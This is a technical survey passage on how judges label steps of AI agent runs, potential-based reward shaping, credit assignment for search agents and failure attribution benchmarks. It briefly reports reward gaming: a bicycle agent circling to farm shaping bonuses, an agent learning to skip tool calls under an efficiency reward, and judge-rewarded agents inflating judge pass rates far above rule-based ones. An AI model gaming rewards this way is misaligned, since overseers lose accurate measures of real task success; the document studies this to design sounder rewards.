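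The annotators labeled finished runs, and the judge received all the screenshots, actions and reasoning in a single request. Some labels need hindsight by definition. For example, if an agent completes a subgoal and then starts over with another method, only the completion in the final attempt counts.

The strongest judge was GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer. Each question counts only if the judge answered the previous ones correctly.

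| Question about the step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible here? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising completion, which usually leaves something visible on the screen. It was much worse at recognising progress, which is what a judge would most need to do during a run. It also marked too few attempts as impossible, 5.1% compared with the annotators' 15.3%, and more reasoning made its feasibility score worse.

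OSWorld-Pro doesn't check the outcome separately. It scores each task by the share of subgoals the agent completed, so subgoal labels and task scores necessarily match closely. The judge got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, and its task scores differed from the human ones by 7 points on average. The benchmark's headline figure is the share of tasks with every subgoal complete, so small errors can add up. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would get all nine or so subgoals in a task right only 57% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster in practice, because a subgoal the agent fails to complete holds up the ones after it.

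The judge's labels also show that good steps can be a weak predictor of good results. Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-5.6-Sol made progress on almost the same share of steps aimed at a feasible subgoal (80.0% and 78.9%), but Qwen finished every subgoal in only 32.1% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal despite 59 consecutive steps without progress.

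### Judges against outcomes

When a judge and an outcome check disagree about a finished run, the check may be the one that is wrong. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents and compared their verdicts with those from the original test sets' rules. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes the rules gave. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, often because an agent had found a valid answer that the rule's author had not foreseen. The best language-model judge, which used a version of GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but the experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes.

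Wan and colleagues found that a judge and the rules disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 runs. A person who did not know which verdict was the judge's agreed with the judge on 48 of those 71.

A failure can also be real when the agent had completed every subgoal. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tracks the share of a task's subgoals that an agent has verifiably completed after each step. If that share reaches 100% and the run still fails, a reviewer checks whether the completed state lasted and whether the agent gave the required final answer. If both are true, the check that failed the run was wrong. Otherwise, the failure is real, because the agent later spoiled its work or failed to report it.

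Judges that are good at predicting outcomes tend to be good at labelling steps. Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two abilities across 20 judges. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains judges only on whether their final verdict is right. This still improved three judges' scores for finding the first error in AgentProcessBench by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, where judging an answer usually requires checking each line. An agent may fail because of something it never did, in which case no step in the record is clearly wrong.

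Step labels can also add useful information to a judge's verdict on the outcome. Fan and colleagues had judges choose one of eight runs for each question in a set from GAIA. The table shows the percentage of chosen runs that were right. For "Both", the judge first kept the runs it expected to succeed, then chose among them by their step labels. The last column repeats this with each step judged on its own, without error propagation.

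| Judge | Outcome verdict only | Share of correct steps only | Both | Both, no propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

All five judges scored higher with both kinds of verdict than with the outcome verdict alone. Taking the most common answer would have scored 49.1%, and choosing perfectly would have scored 77.4%. Even with both kinds of verdict, two judges did no better than taking the most common answer. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the largest gain over the outcome verdict alone is eight questions and the smallest is one.

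Without error propagation, the thinking version of DeepSeek got seven fewer questions right and Gemini three fewer, while the plain DeepSeek got two more. Propagation could plausibly help a capable judge because it makes a run's share of correct steps depend on how early the run went wrong and whether the agent recovered. The step score therefore contains some of the same information as an outcome forecast. But if a weak judge picks the wrong first error, propagation spreads that mistake over the rest of the run.

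The rate at which a judge and an outcome check disagree can change during training. Wan and colleagues trained an agent with several judges as the source of reward and also scored its runs with the ordinary rules. With a judge called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the rules. The judge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the rules' at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. With SeekJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points and the rules' by 9.5. Training pushes an agent toward whatever its judge accepts, so an agreement rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

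Even so, agents trained on SeekJudge's rewards did better on new tasks than agents trained on the rules, by 3.3 points on average with a standard error of 1.15. In that experiment, every step in a run shared one reward, which included the average of the run's step scores. Giving each step its own score as well produced no consistent gain, with changes in success rates ranging from −10.0 to +10.3 points depending on the agent and the application.

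### One run under three labelling rules

The share of wrong steps is 32% in AgentProcessBench, by the same rough weighting as before, and 9% in CUAStepBench. In OSWorld-Pro, 40% of steps made no progress. The agents and tasks differ, but so do the rules, and rules alone can produce gaps this large. Here is how an annotator might label the four steps of the sales-report run:

| Step | Fan and colleagues, diagnosis false | Fan and colleagues, diagnosis debatable | Wan and colleagues |
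|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the test file | +1 | +1 | right |
| Adopts the wrong diagnosis | −1 | 0 | wrong |
| Makes a clean edit based on it | −1 | +1 | wrong |
| Runs the tests, which fail | −1 | +1 | right |

An annotator who knows that the time-zone theory is false will mark it −1, and the −1 then propagates to every later step. Another annotator may follow the warning against hindsight and mark the theory 0, because it fitted the evidence at the time and the instructions give 0 to a step whose correctness is debatable on the available evidence. A 0 doesn't propagate, so the edit and the test can both count as correct. Under the harm rule in CUAStepBench, the diagnosis and the edit are wrong, but running the tests counts as correct because it did no damage. The share of correct steps in this failed run is therefore 25%, 75% or 50%, respectively.

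Other choices about how to judge steps affect the rate of disagreement as much. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, score steps so that one early obstacle doesn't lower the agent's score on everything after it. They also excuse failures outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password gets full marks for its process, although the user gets nothing. Mohammadi describes the opposite case, in which the customer gets the right refund but the agent skipped a required check. Both definitions create disagreement with the outcome on purpose, because they separate what the agent did from what happened.

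Step labels also depend on who applies the rule. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) compared labels from a fixed rule with labels from a language model on the same steps of web and phone tasks. The two agreed on 74% to 82% of steps, and where they differed, the model had mostly changed "unproductive" to "productive". A benchmark's difficulty can also depend on which steps it includes. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports 71.4% accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter judge on CUARewardBench, which labels only the key good and bad actions, not the many steps in between.

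Agents can recover from wrong steps, which weakens the link between steps and outcomes however carefully annotators work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers a judge whose step scores are perfectly calibrated, so steps it gives a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time. Those scores still don't reliably predict whether the run will succeed, because an agent that retries a failed call or changes its plan can succeed after a wrong step. Two agents with the same rate of wrong steps can therefore have very different success rates if one is better at noticing its mistakes. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators may all agree that a step is defective even when it had no identifiable effect on the result.

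A judge's accuracy varies from one set of runs to the next, even when its method stays the same. Rosset and colleagues report that the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85.3% of runs in its original test and 78.7% in a later one. On their own set of runs, it passed at least 45% of those that people had marked as failures. To estimate how often a judge will be wrong about a particular agent, a developer has to label a sample of that agent's runs, using the same definition of a good step that the judge will use, and label a new sample when the agent changes.

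## Whether useful exploration can be told from waste

Neutral steps are hard to label partly because gathering information doesn't change the task itself. After an agent reads a file, the program still has the same fault and fails the same tests. Only the agent's knowledge has changed, and that helps only if it leads the agent to do something better later. A judge assessing the step as it happens has to guess whether it will.

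### A fault in one of two modules

Suppose a program has a fault in one of two modules, and the agent has time to repair only one. If it picks at random, it succeeds half the time. If it reads a log first, it can identify the faulty module in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the log contains nothing useful and the agent still has to guess. Reading the log therefore gives a chance of success of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which is 0.40 higher than guessing straight away.

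A judge that counts progress, such as modules repaired or tests passed, gives the reading nothing, because the agent hasn't repaired anything yet. A judge that looks back over the finished run can see when the log helped, but is likely to call the reading a waste when it didn't:

| After the agent reads the log | Share of runs | Outcome | Likely hindsight verdict on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
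| The log shows the faulty module | 80% | Success | Useful |
| The log is no help, and the agent guesses right | 10% | Success | Waste |
| The log is no help, and the agent guesses wrong | 10% | Failure | Waste |

In the last two rows, reading the log turned out to be a waste, but choosing to read it was still a good decision because the agent couldn't know what the log contained. The decision reflected skill, while the unhelpful log was bad luck that cut the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.50.

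All the failures are in the last row. A developer who studied only failed runs would find that reading the log had never helped, and might train the agent to stop doing it. Measures that sort exploration by outcome have a related problem. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) separates effective from wasted exploration partly by whether the run succeeded. Such a measure could count reading the same useless log as effective in the second row and wasted in the third, even though the only difference is a lucky guess.

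Running continuations doesn't fully solve this either. When a developer restores the situation just before the agent reads the log, the log has the same contents every time. If those contents are unhelpful, the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it reads them, so the reading looks worthless. The 0.90 figure is an average over many faults that look alike to the agent at that point, and a judge can learn it only from many tasks.

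### Predicting whether a step will help

A judge with that kind of experience might recognise useful exploration in advance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, tested this by having judges label a proposed step before the agent carried it out. The judges saw the history and the agent's reasoning. They labelled a step critical if it would close an important gap in the solution, exploratory if it would reduce uncertainty or test a plausible idea, and noisy if it offered little expected progress.

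The test had 3,000 decisions from web search, command-line work and software engineering. Sun and colleagues' specially trained judge reached a macro-F1 of 70.5%, and the best general-purpose model reached 59.9%. The trained judge did best on software engineering (77.8%) and worst on search (60.9%), where results are perhaps hardest to predict.

These scores show that some foresight is possible, but they probably overstate how well the judges do. Sun and colleagues kept only decisions with consistent labels in the test, which would have removed many doubtful cases. Their trained judge also learned from labels that another model wrote after reading whole successful runs. That model could easily have labelled a sensible search "noisy" if the search found nothing. We also can't tell from the macro-F1 how often a judge mistook exploration for noise.

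### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

When developers reward an agent along the way, it may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of finishing the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this.

In a well-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified version. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and back again therefore gives a net gain of 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward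 than one that reaches the goal.

The remedy is to give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to reward only changes in it:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, which is 1 if they are not discounted. In the bicycle example, the potential could rise by 3 with every move toward the goal and fall by 3 with every move away. Going forward and back would then earn no net bonus, and the agent would lose 2 for the two moves.

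This leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a discount, the intermediate potentials cancel out, as the intermediate values of *V* did in the sales-report run. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total extra reward is −Φ(start), whatever the agent does in between. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same is true of the actions available at any one point:

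*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so every action keeps its advantage. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, only this kind of change and rescaling the original reward are guaranteed not to make a worse policy come out best.

The condition about the end of the run is easy to overlook. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states it for tasks of finite length. Without it, an agent that reaches a high potential and then fails keeps the reward for getting close. Rewarding each milestone only once doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which runs the agent prefers.

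A potential can be badly wrong without changing the best policy, but a good one helps the agent learn sooner. In the two-module example, if Φ counts repaired modules, reading the log earns no reward, so the agent has to learn the benefit of reading from outcomes alone. Suppose instead that Φ is the agent's chance of success if it repaired a module immediately. That chance starts at 0.5, rises to 1 if the log shows the faulty module, and otherwise stays at 0.5. Reading the log then earns 0.5 in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest. The average reward of 0.40 equals the amount by which reading raises the agent's chance of success.

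### Crediting searches for the evidence they find

Nobody knows these chances in a real task, so a developer needs a substitute measure that an agent can raise by learning something. One candidate in training is how strongly the agent's findings point to the right answer. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

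After each search, a frozen copy of the agent's model receives the question and all the documents found so far. The potential is the log-probability that this copy gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The copy doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or search queries. If it did, the agent could raise the potential by writing likely answers without finding any evidence.

An agent can make up to three searches, and the version of the method that scored best credits search *k* with

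(Φ after the last search − Φ before search *k*) / 6,

where 6 is a fixed scaling factor. The credit includes what later searches found, since an early search may have made them possible. In an illustration from the paper, the potential starts at −8 and becomes −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The first search gets 1/6, the second gets −1/2 and the third gets 0. A search that returns no new documents can't get positive credit, however much the next one finds.

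The method then compares each credit with those from other attempts at the same question. It adds at most 0.2 to the usual GRPO credit, or subtracts at most 0.2, for the search and the reasoning just before it. Wang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 51,713 questions from seven sets. The figures are the average percentage of answers that matched a reference answer:

| Training method | 3B agent | 7B agent |
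|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | 37.0 | 41.1 |
| Evidence-based credit | 38.2 | 42.6 |

The gain over GRPO is substantial for the larger agent but only a point for the smaller one. Changing how a variant of the method compared attempts moved the smaller agent's score by more than that, two points.

GRPO provides no training signal from a question when every attempt fails. Evidence-based credit still differed between searches in 97.8% of such cases for the smaller agent. It also differed in 98.0% of them under a variant that credited only the search query and not the reasoning before it, but that variant scored 35.3%, below GRPO. Credit therefore has to reach the decision that made the search useful, as well as differ between steps.

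The smaller agent also repeated itself less. GRPO raised the share of runs with a duplicate query from 24% to 42%, while evidence-based credit kept it at 25%. One question asked where the country with the ISO code CV is located. The GRPO agent ran the same search three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The other agent found that name, searched for its location and correctly answered that it was in the central Atlantic. Less repetition can't explain the larger agent's gain, because its duplicate rate was higher with evidence-based credit (8.4%) than with GRPO (0.7%).

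Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a document can supply a necessary intermediate fact without making the final answer more likely. In the Cabo Verde question, if the model doesn't know where Cabo Verde is, the search that finds the name earns credit only when a later search finds the location.

### Estimating the usefulness of a fact

Another approach is to ask which facts turn up in successful runs. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), an agent called FactAgent writes what it learns into a list of short facts. The method groups facts with the same meaning across six attempts at a question and gives each group a utility:

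utility = (*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1) − (success rate of all six attempts).

*N* is the number of runs that contain the fact, and *S* is how many of those succeeded. The added constants stop one lucky run from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose three of the six runs succeed, and a fact appears in four of the six, including all three successes. Its utility is 3.5/5 − 0.5 = 0.20.

The potential is the sum of the utilities of the facts recorded so far, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. A step that records a new fact receives the change in potential as its reward, and 20% of that goes back to the search that found the fact. Recording the same fact again earns no reward, and repeating a search brings a penalty of 0.01.

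With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly, compared with 40.5% when it trained on outcomes alone and 45.4% when searches got no share of the reward. The gain was largest on questions that need several documents, where accuracy rose from 31.4% to 45.8%. Some of the gain only makes up for the agent's unusual format, since outcome training failed to teach it to record useful facts. Search-R1, an outcome-trained agent that keeps an ordinary text history, scored 43.2%.

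The utility measures a fact's association with success, which can differ a lot from its usefulness. If all six runs find a fact and three succeed, its utility is 3.5/7 − 0.5 = 0, even if no run could have succeeded without it. If all six runs fail, the formula gives +0.25 to a fact that only one run found and +0.07 to a fact that all six found, so the rarer fact scores higher with no evidence that it was useful. Evidence-based credit avoids this problem because it checks the findings against the correct answer.

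Neither method keeps the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses it because the method rescales and limits the credit. The FactAgent paper claims the guarantee, but its method adds each change in potential directly to the credit of the steps that produced it. The proof requires an agent to count later changes too, so that they can cancel earlier ones.

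Both methods also credit a search for what it found rather than for being worth trying. If they worked the same way on the two-module example, the agent would get no credit for reading a log that didn't help. This does little harm in training, because the agent also gets credit in the 80% of cases where the log helps, so on average training still encourages reading it. But if the same credit were used to judge a single reading, it would be wrong in the 20% of cases where the log doesn't help.

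A developer can reduce the harm by not penalizing actions just because they earned no credit. *STAMP* (2026) credits the action that first uncovers evidence the agent later verifies, even if the run fails, and leaves all other intermediate actions unjudged. *EG-GRPO* (2026) likewise credits each piece of evidence only once, at the turn where it first appears.

### Penalising unnecessary steps

Some developers penalise steps that seem unnecessary, and agents take many of them. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs on GAIA's research questions and found that the agents could have skipped or merged 68.0% of their tool calls without losing any evidence for the answer. Because this figure is based on hindsight, it would count a sensible search that found nothing as removable, so the share of bad choices is probably lower.

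The phone maker vivo built such a penalty into the training of an agent that operates phone apps. According to vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), a model judge reads the whole run and decides how many subgoals the task required. The run's reward is

0.5 × (required subgoals reached / required subgoals) + 0.5 × (required subgoals / steps taken).

The first part gives an unfinished run credit for getting as far as it did. The second is meant to stop the agent from reaching its goal by a long detour, since it trains on real phones, where long sequences take more time and carry more risk. The judge also labels each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course, because a single reward for the run can't show which step caused a failure.

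When the two parts are added, an agent can make up for failing the task by taking fewer steps. On a task with four required subgoals, an agent that reaches two of them in four steps gets 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, the same score as an agent that finishes the task in eight steps (0.50 + 0.25).

In the two-module example, the result depends on whether the judge thinks the log was necessary. Suppose the judge counts only the repair as required:

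- An agent that guesses straight away gets 1 for a success and 0.5 for a failure, an average of 0.75.
- An agent that reads the log first gets 0.75 for a success and 0.25 for a failure, an average of 0.70.

Training on this reward would favour guessing, even though guessing fails five times as often as reading the log. If the judge instead counts reading the log as required whenever the log helped, reading averages 0.90 and scores higher than guessing.

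The step labels can also penalize a harmless step heavily, because training compares each label with the average for its run. In a run with four necessary steps and one "harmless" step, the harmless step gets a step credit of about −2 and each necessary step gets about +0.5.

Training on live phones raised the agent's success rate on the team's basic test from 74.9% to 82.0%, and a more consistent judge raised it from 72.5% to 77.4% on a harder test. But none of the published ablations removes the penalty for extra steps, so these figures don't show whether the penalty helped. The penalty may suit short phone tasks, where the necessary steps are fairly predictable, better than an open-ended search for a software fault.

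Ye and colleagues penalise extra calls but prioritise success. They multiply the value of the result by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and limit partial credit so that a failed run always scores below a successful one. They also set each task's expected number of calls before training and penalise the agent for evidence it never gathered. Without these safeguards, an agent can learn to save calls by making none. Their 27-billion-parameter agent began to do this when they trained it with a conventional efficiency reward.

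On GAIA, five of the six tested settings raised the success rate and reduced the number of calls. On four other question sets, the 9-billion-parameter agent made fewer calls but answered fewer questions correctly.

### Waste that a judge can recognise at once

Repeating an identical action in an unchanged situation is the clearest case of waste, and a program can detect it by comparing the action with earlier ones. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) measures unproductive behaviour by the rate of identical actions. Its agent took about 22 steps per household task in ALFWorld, compared with about 32 for an agent trained with GiGPO.

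Repeating a call can be sensible if something has changed. An agent should run the tests again after an edit, and may need to check twice whether a page has loaded. Ye and colleagues therefore count a call as repeated only if its result also closely matches the earlier one. This check has to wait for the call's result, but not for the end of the run. A reworded search that returns only documents the agent has already seen can also be detected once its results arrive, though comparing document labels will miss the same text in a different article.

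Ye and colleagues found that calls that added no information were the most common kind of waste but the least harmful. Repeated calls were more strongly associated with wrong answers, partly because some agents got stuck in a loop until they ran out of calls. Clues that the agent found but never used also had a stronger association with wrong answers, but a judge can't identify those until the agent has had a chance to use them.

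Steps are hard to judge when they bring in something new whose relevance isn't yet clear, like the twelfth source file mentioned earlier. A step that finds nothing can still help. If the fault could be in any of three modules, ruling one out raises the chance of a correct guess from one in three to one in two. To tell such a step from aimless reading, a judge has to know which possibilities the agent was still considering, and the run may not show them unless the agent wrote them down.

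## Whether a plausible step that loses the task can be recognised

Even when an agent writes down its reasoning, a mistake can be convincing. In the sales-report run, any judge could read the time-zone theory, and it fitted everything the agent had seen. A judge has the best chance of spotting such a step after the run has failed, when the whole record is available. Researchers call finding the step that caused the failure "failure attribution". Before they can measure how well judges do it, they have to decide which step counts as the right answer.

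### Two definitions of the step that lost the task

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an action in a failed run as a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the agents carried on from there. A mistake doesn't count if the run would have failed without it. The judge has to name the earliest decisive error.

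That differs from the decisive step:

- Decisive error: the earliest *t* at which a correct action in place of *a*ₜ changes *R* from 0 to 1.
- Decisive step: the *t* with the largest fall, *V*(before step *t*) − *V*(after step *t*).

Both definitions pick the diagnosis in the sales-report run, since the right diagnosis would have given a 90% chance of success. But they differ on the edit that followed. Repairing the date filter instead would probably have made the run succeed, so the edit is also a decisive error, though not the earliest. However, *V* didn't fall at the edit, because the agent always makes that edit after that diagnosis.

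Habitual mistakes show the widest gap between how much a mistake lowers the chance of success and how much correcting it would raise that chance. Suppose an agent makes the same false assumption in 95% of its attempts at a task, succeeds 10% of the time after making it, and succeeds 90% of the time otherwise. Its chance of success before that step is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, or 14%. Making the assumption lowers this by only 4 percentage points, while correcting it would raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%.

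One difficulty with the counterfactual definition is deciding how much the person making the correction may know. Someone who already knew about the date filter could replace the first step, reading the test file, with the finished repair. That step would then count as the earliest decisive error, even though it was a good one. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the correction to be feasible, but that doesn't settle how much the person may know.

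A success after a correction may also be due to chance. If the agent started again after reading the test file, with nothing corrected, it would succeed 70% of the time, so one success is poor evidence that the correction was responsible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object to replaying runs for a related reason. Changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so different replays can point to different causes. Their judge instead estimates the effect of a correction from the log.

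### Scores on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The best method they tested in 2025 correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases. Always choosing the first step would have been correct in about 12%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues compared their method, ReCast, with earlier ones. ReCast passes the record of a run through a language model and uses a small trained network to rank the steps from the model's internal activations at each one. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. One part of Who&When covers systems designed by an algorithm, and the other covers systems designed by hand. Who&When Pro is a later benchmark with deliberately planted errors.

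| Method | Who&When, algorithm-designed | Who&When, hand-designed | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 16.1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| CHIEF, which traces causes back through the log | 39.8 | 24.1 | not tested |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

The hand-designed part has only 58 runs, so ReCast's lead over CHIEF there is about five runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends subtracting the score of the best rule that uses only a step's position, because such a rule can do well without reading anything. Subtracting the first row's score from ReCast's 45.4% leaves at most 29 points that come from reading the steps.

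These scores also measure agreement with people who read logs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines the step to be found by what would happen if it were corrected, but its annotators identified that step by reading the logs. Nobody reran the systems to check. If a plausible mistake fooled the annotators, a judge that found it would be marked wrong.

### Why planted errors are easier

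Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *RecordRoute* that high accuracy on planted failures carries over poorly to failures that agents produce on their own. Their method ranks steps by the words and strings of letters in them. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of the planted failures in Who&When Pro, but in 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant, even though they trained it on labelled failures from that set.

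*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) provides much of the explanation. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step in isolation, so it couldn't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system in Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of the runs of another. In one of these runs, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The classifier caught this error from the wording of a single step, whereas a person would catch it by comparing the two.

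The first system's runs contained a second clue to where the error was. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs because of how the benchmark's builders planted the errors. Judges trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, those judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while general-purpose judges' scores fell by at most 9.

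On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read everything up to the current step, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came largely from different types of task, which may account for part of the gap. But a time-zone theory that fits all the evidence has no odd wording for a judge to notice, so scores on planted errors are weak evidence of whether a judge would find it.

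### Measuring where failed runs were lost

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the more direct approach of measuring how *V* changed along real failed runs by restarting the agent from points within them. They then compared the results with judges' labels.

Shen and colleagues' main agent was a 27-billion-parameter model that repairs software in up to 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified eight times each, solving 77 of them every time and 28 never. They took failures only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times. On a task the agent almost never solves, a bad step can't lower the chance of success by much.

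To restore the situation after a given step, a program started a fresh copy of the software environment and reran the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, it compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. Shen and colleagues dropped any run in which something else differed. This removed about a quarter of the runs, usually because a command had printed something random, and left 47 failed runs. A second study with a weaker, 9-billion-parameter agent added 60 more.

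They began by running eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the estimated chance of success fell by at least 0.25 between neighbouring points, they searched the steps in between. They then raised the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest fall. The 47 runs took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 each. Each continuation had only the steps left from the original 100, so *V* here means the chance of succeeding within that limit.

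They also certified a point of no return for every run, defined as the earliest step from which the upper 95% confidence limit on *V* stays at or below 0.15. The limit is 0.10 if all 24 continuations from a step fail and 0.19 if one succeeds, so a step qualifies only if all 24 fail. This test is cautious. After the time-zone diagnosis, the true chance of success was 0.10, but all 24 continuations would fail only 8% of the time, so the procedure would usually certify a later step.

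Four OpenAI models judged the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones without being told the outcomes. For each run, they named the first mistake or reported that there was none. Their instructions defined a mistake as a "state-changing Thought or Action" that was wrong given the available evidence and contributed to failure.

### What the judges marked

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers on failed runs named the decisive step:

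| Judge | Before the decisive step | At it | After it | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |

The older judges tended to mark steps too late, often when the task was already lost. The newer ones more often marked an early step, before the largest fall in *V*. They also answered "no mistake" less often on failed runs, but they found mistakes in most of the successful runs too. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected. Shen and colleagues didn't run continuations from the successful runs, so we don't know whether *V* fell at the marked steps. But the instructions asked for mistakes that contribute to failure, so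 the judges shouldn't have marked any in a successful run.

For 107 of the 162 labels on failed runs (66%), the estimated chance of success didn't fall at the labelled step. The estimates used as few as 16 continuations on each side of the step, so they will have missed some small falls. They would miss a true fall from 0.40 to 0.30 about a third of the time, but a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 only about 3% of the time. The judges therefore can't have found many large losses that the estimates missed.

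One failed run shows how a reader can miss the step that loses the task. The agent was fixing the spacing between parts of a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the program, and 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided the fault must be in another part and ran a harmless file search there. None of the 32 continuations after that succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

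This was typical. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In 81% of runs it was a read, a step where the agent looks at something without changing it. But reads made up 75% of all steps, so a judge could not find the decisive step by suspecting reads. Edits made up 6% of decisive steps but 31% of the judges' labels. The judges' instructions may have contributed by asking for "state-changing" mistakes, which could steer a judge away from a file search even when the thought behind it was wrong.

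A human annotator did no better than the models at finding the decisive step. The annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs and named a mistake in 23, but only two of those labels fell at the decisive step. For Claude Opus 5.5, following the same procedure, it was one of 19. Both flagged successful runs much less often, with the human flagging one of ten and Claude none.

Exact matches alone are an unfair test of the labels, because the measurement itself is imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their full procedure on the same runs, it found the same decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The two GPT-6 judges came within three steps in 32% of runs, a much better result than 7 out of 188. The share of a run's total loss that lay within one step of their labels was 16%, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. Reading the run therefore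 helps, but not enough to find the decisive step reliably.

### Sudden and gradual loss

Often no single step loses the task. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one fall accounts for at least half of the combined falls in *V*, and erosion otherwise. They smooth the estimates first so that noise doesn't look like a series of small losses. The sales-report run is a cliff, because the diagnosis accounts for 0.60 of the total fall of 0.70. If an agent's chance of success drops from 0.75 to zero in five equal falls, the failure is erosion, because each fall is only a fifth of the total.

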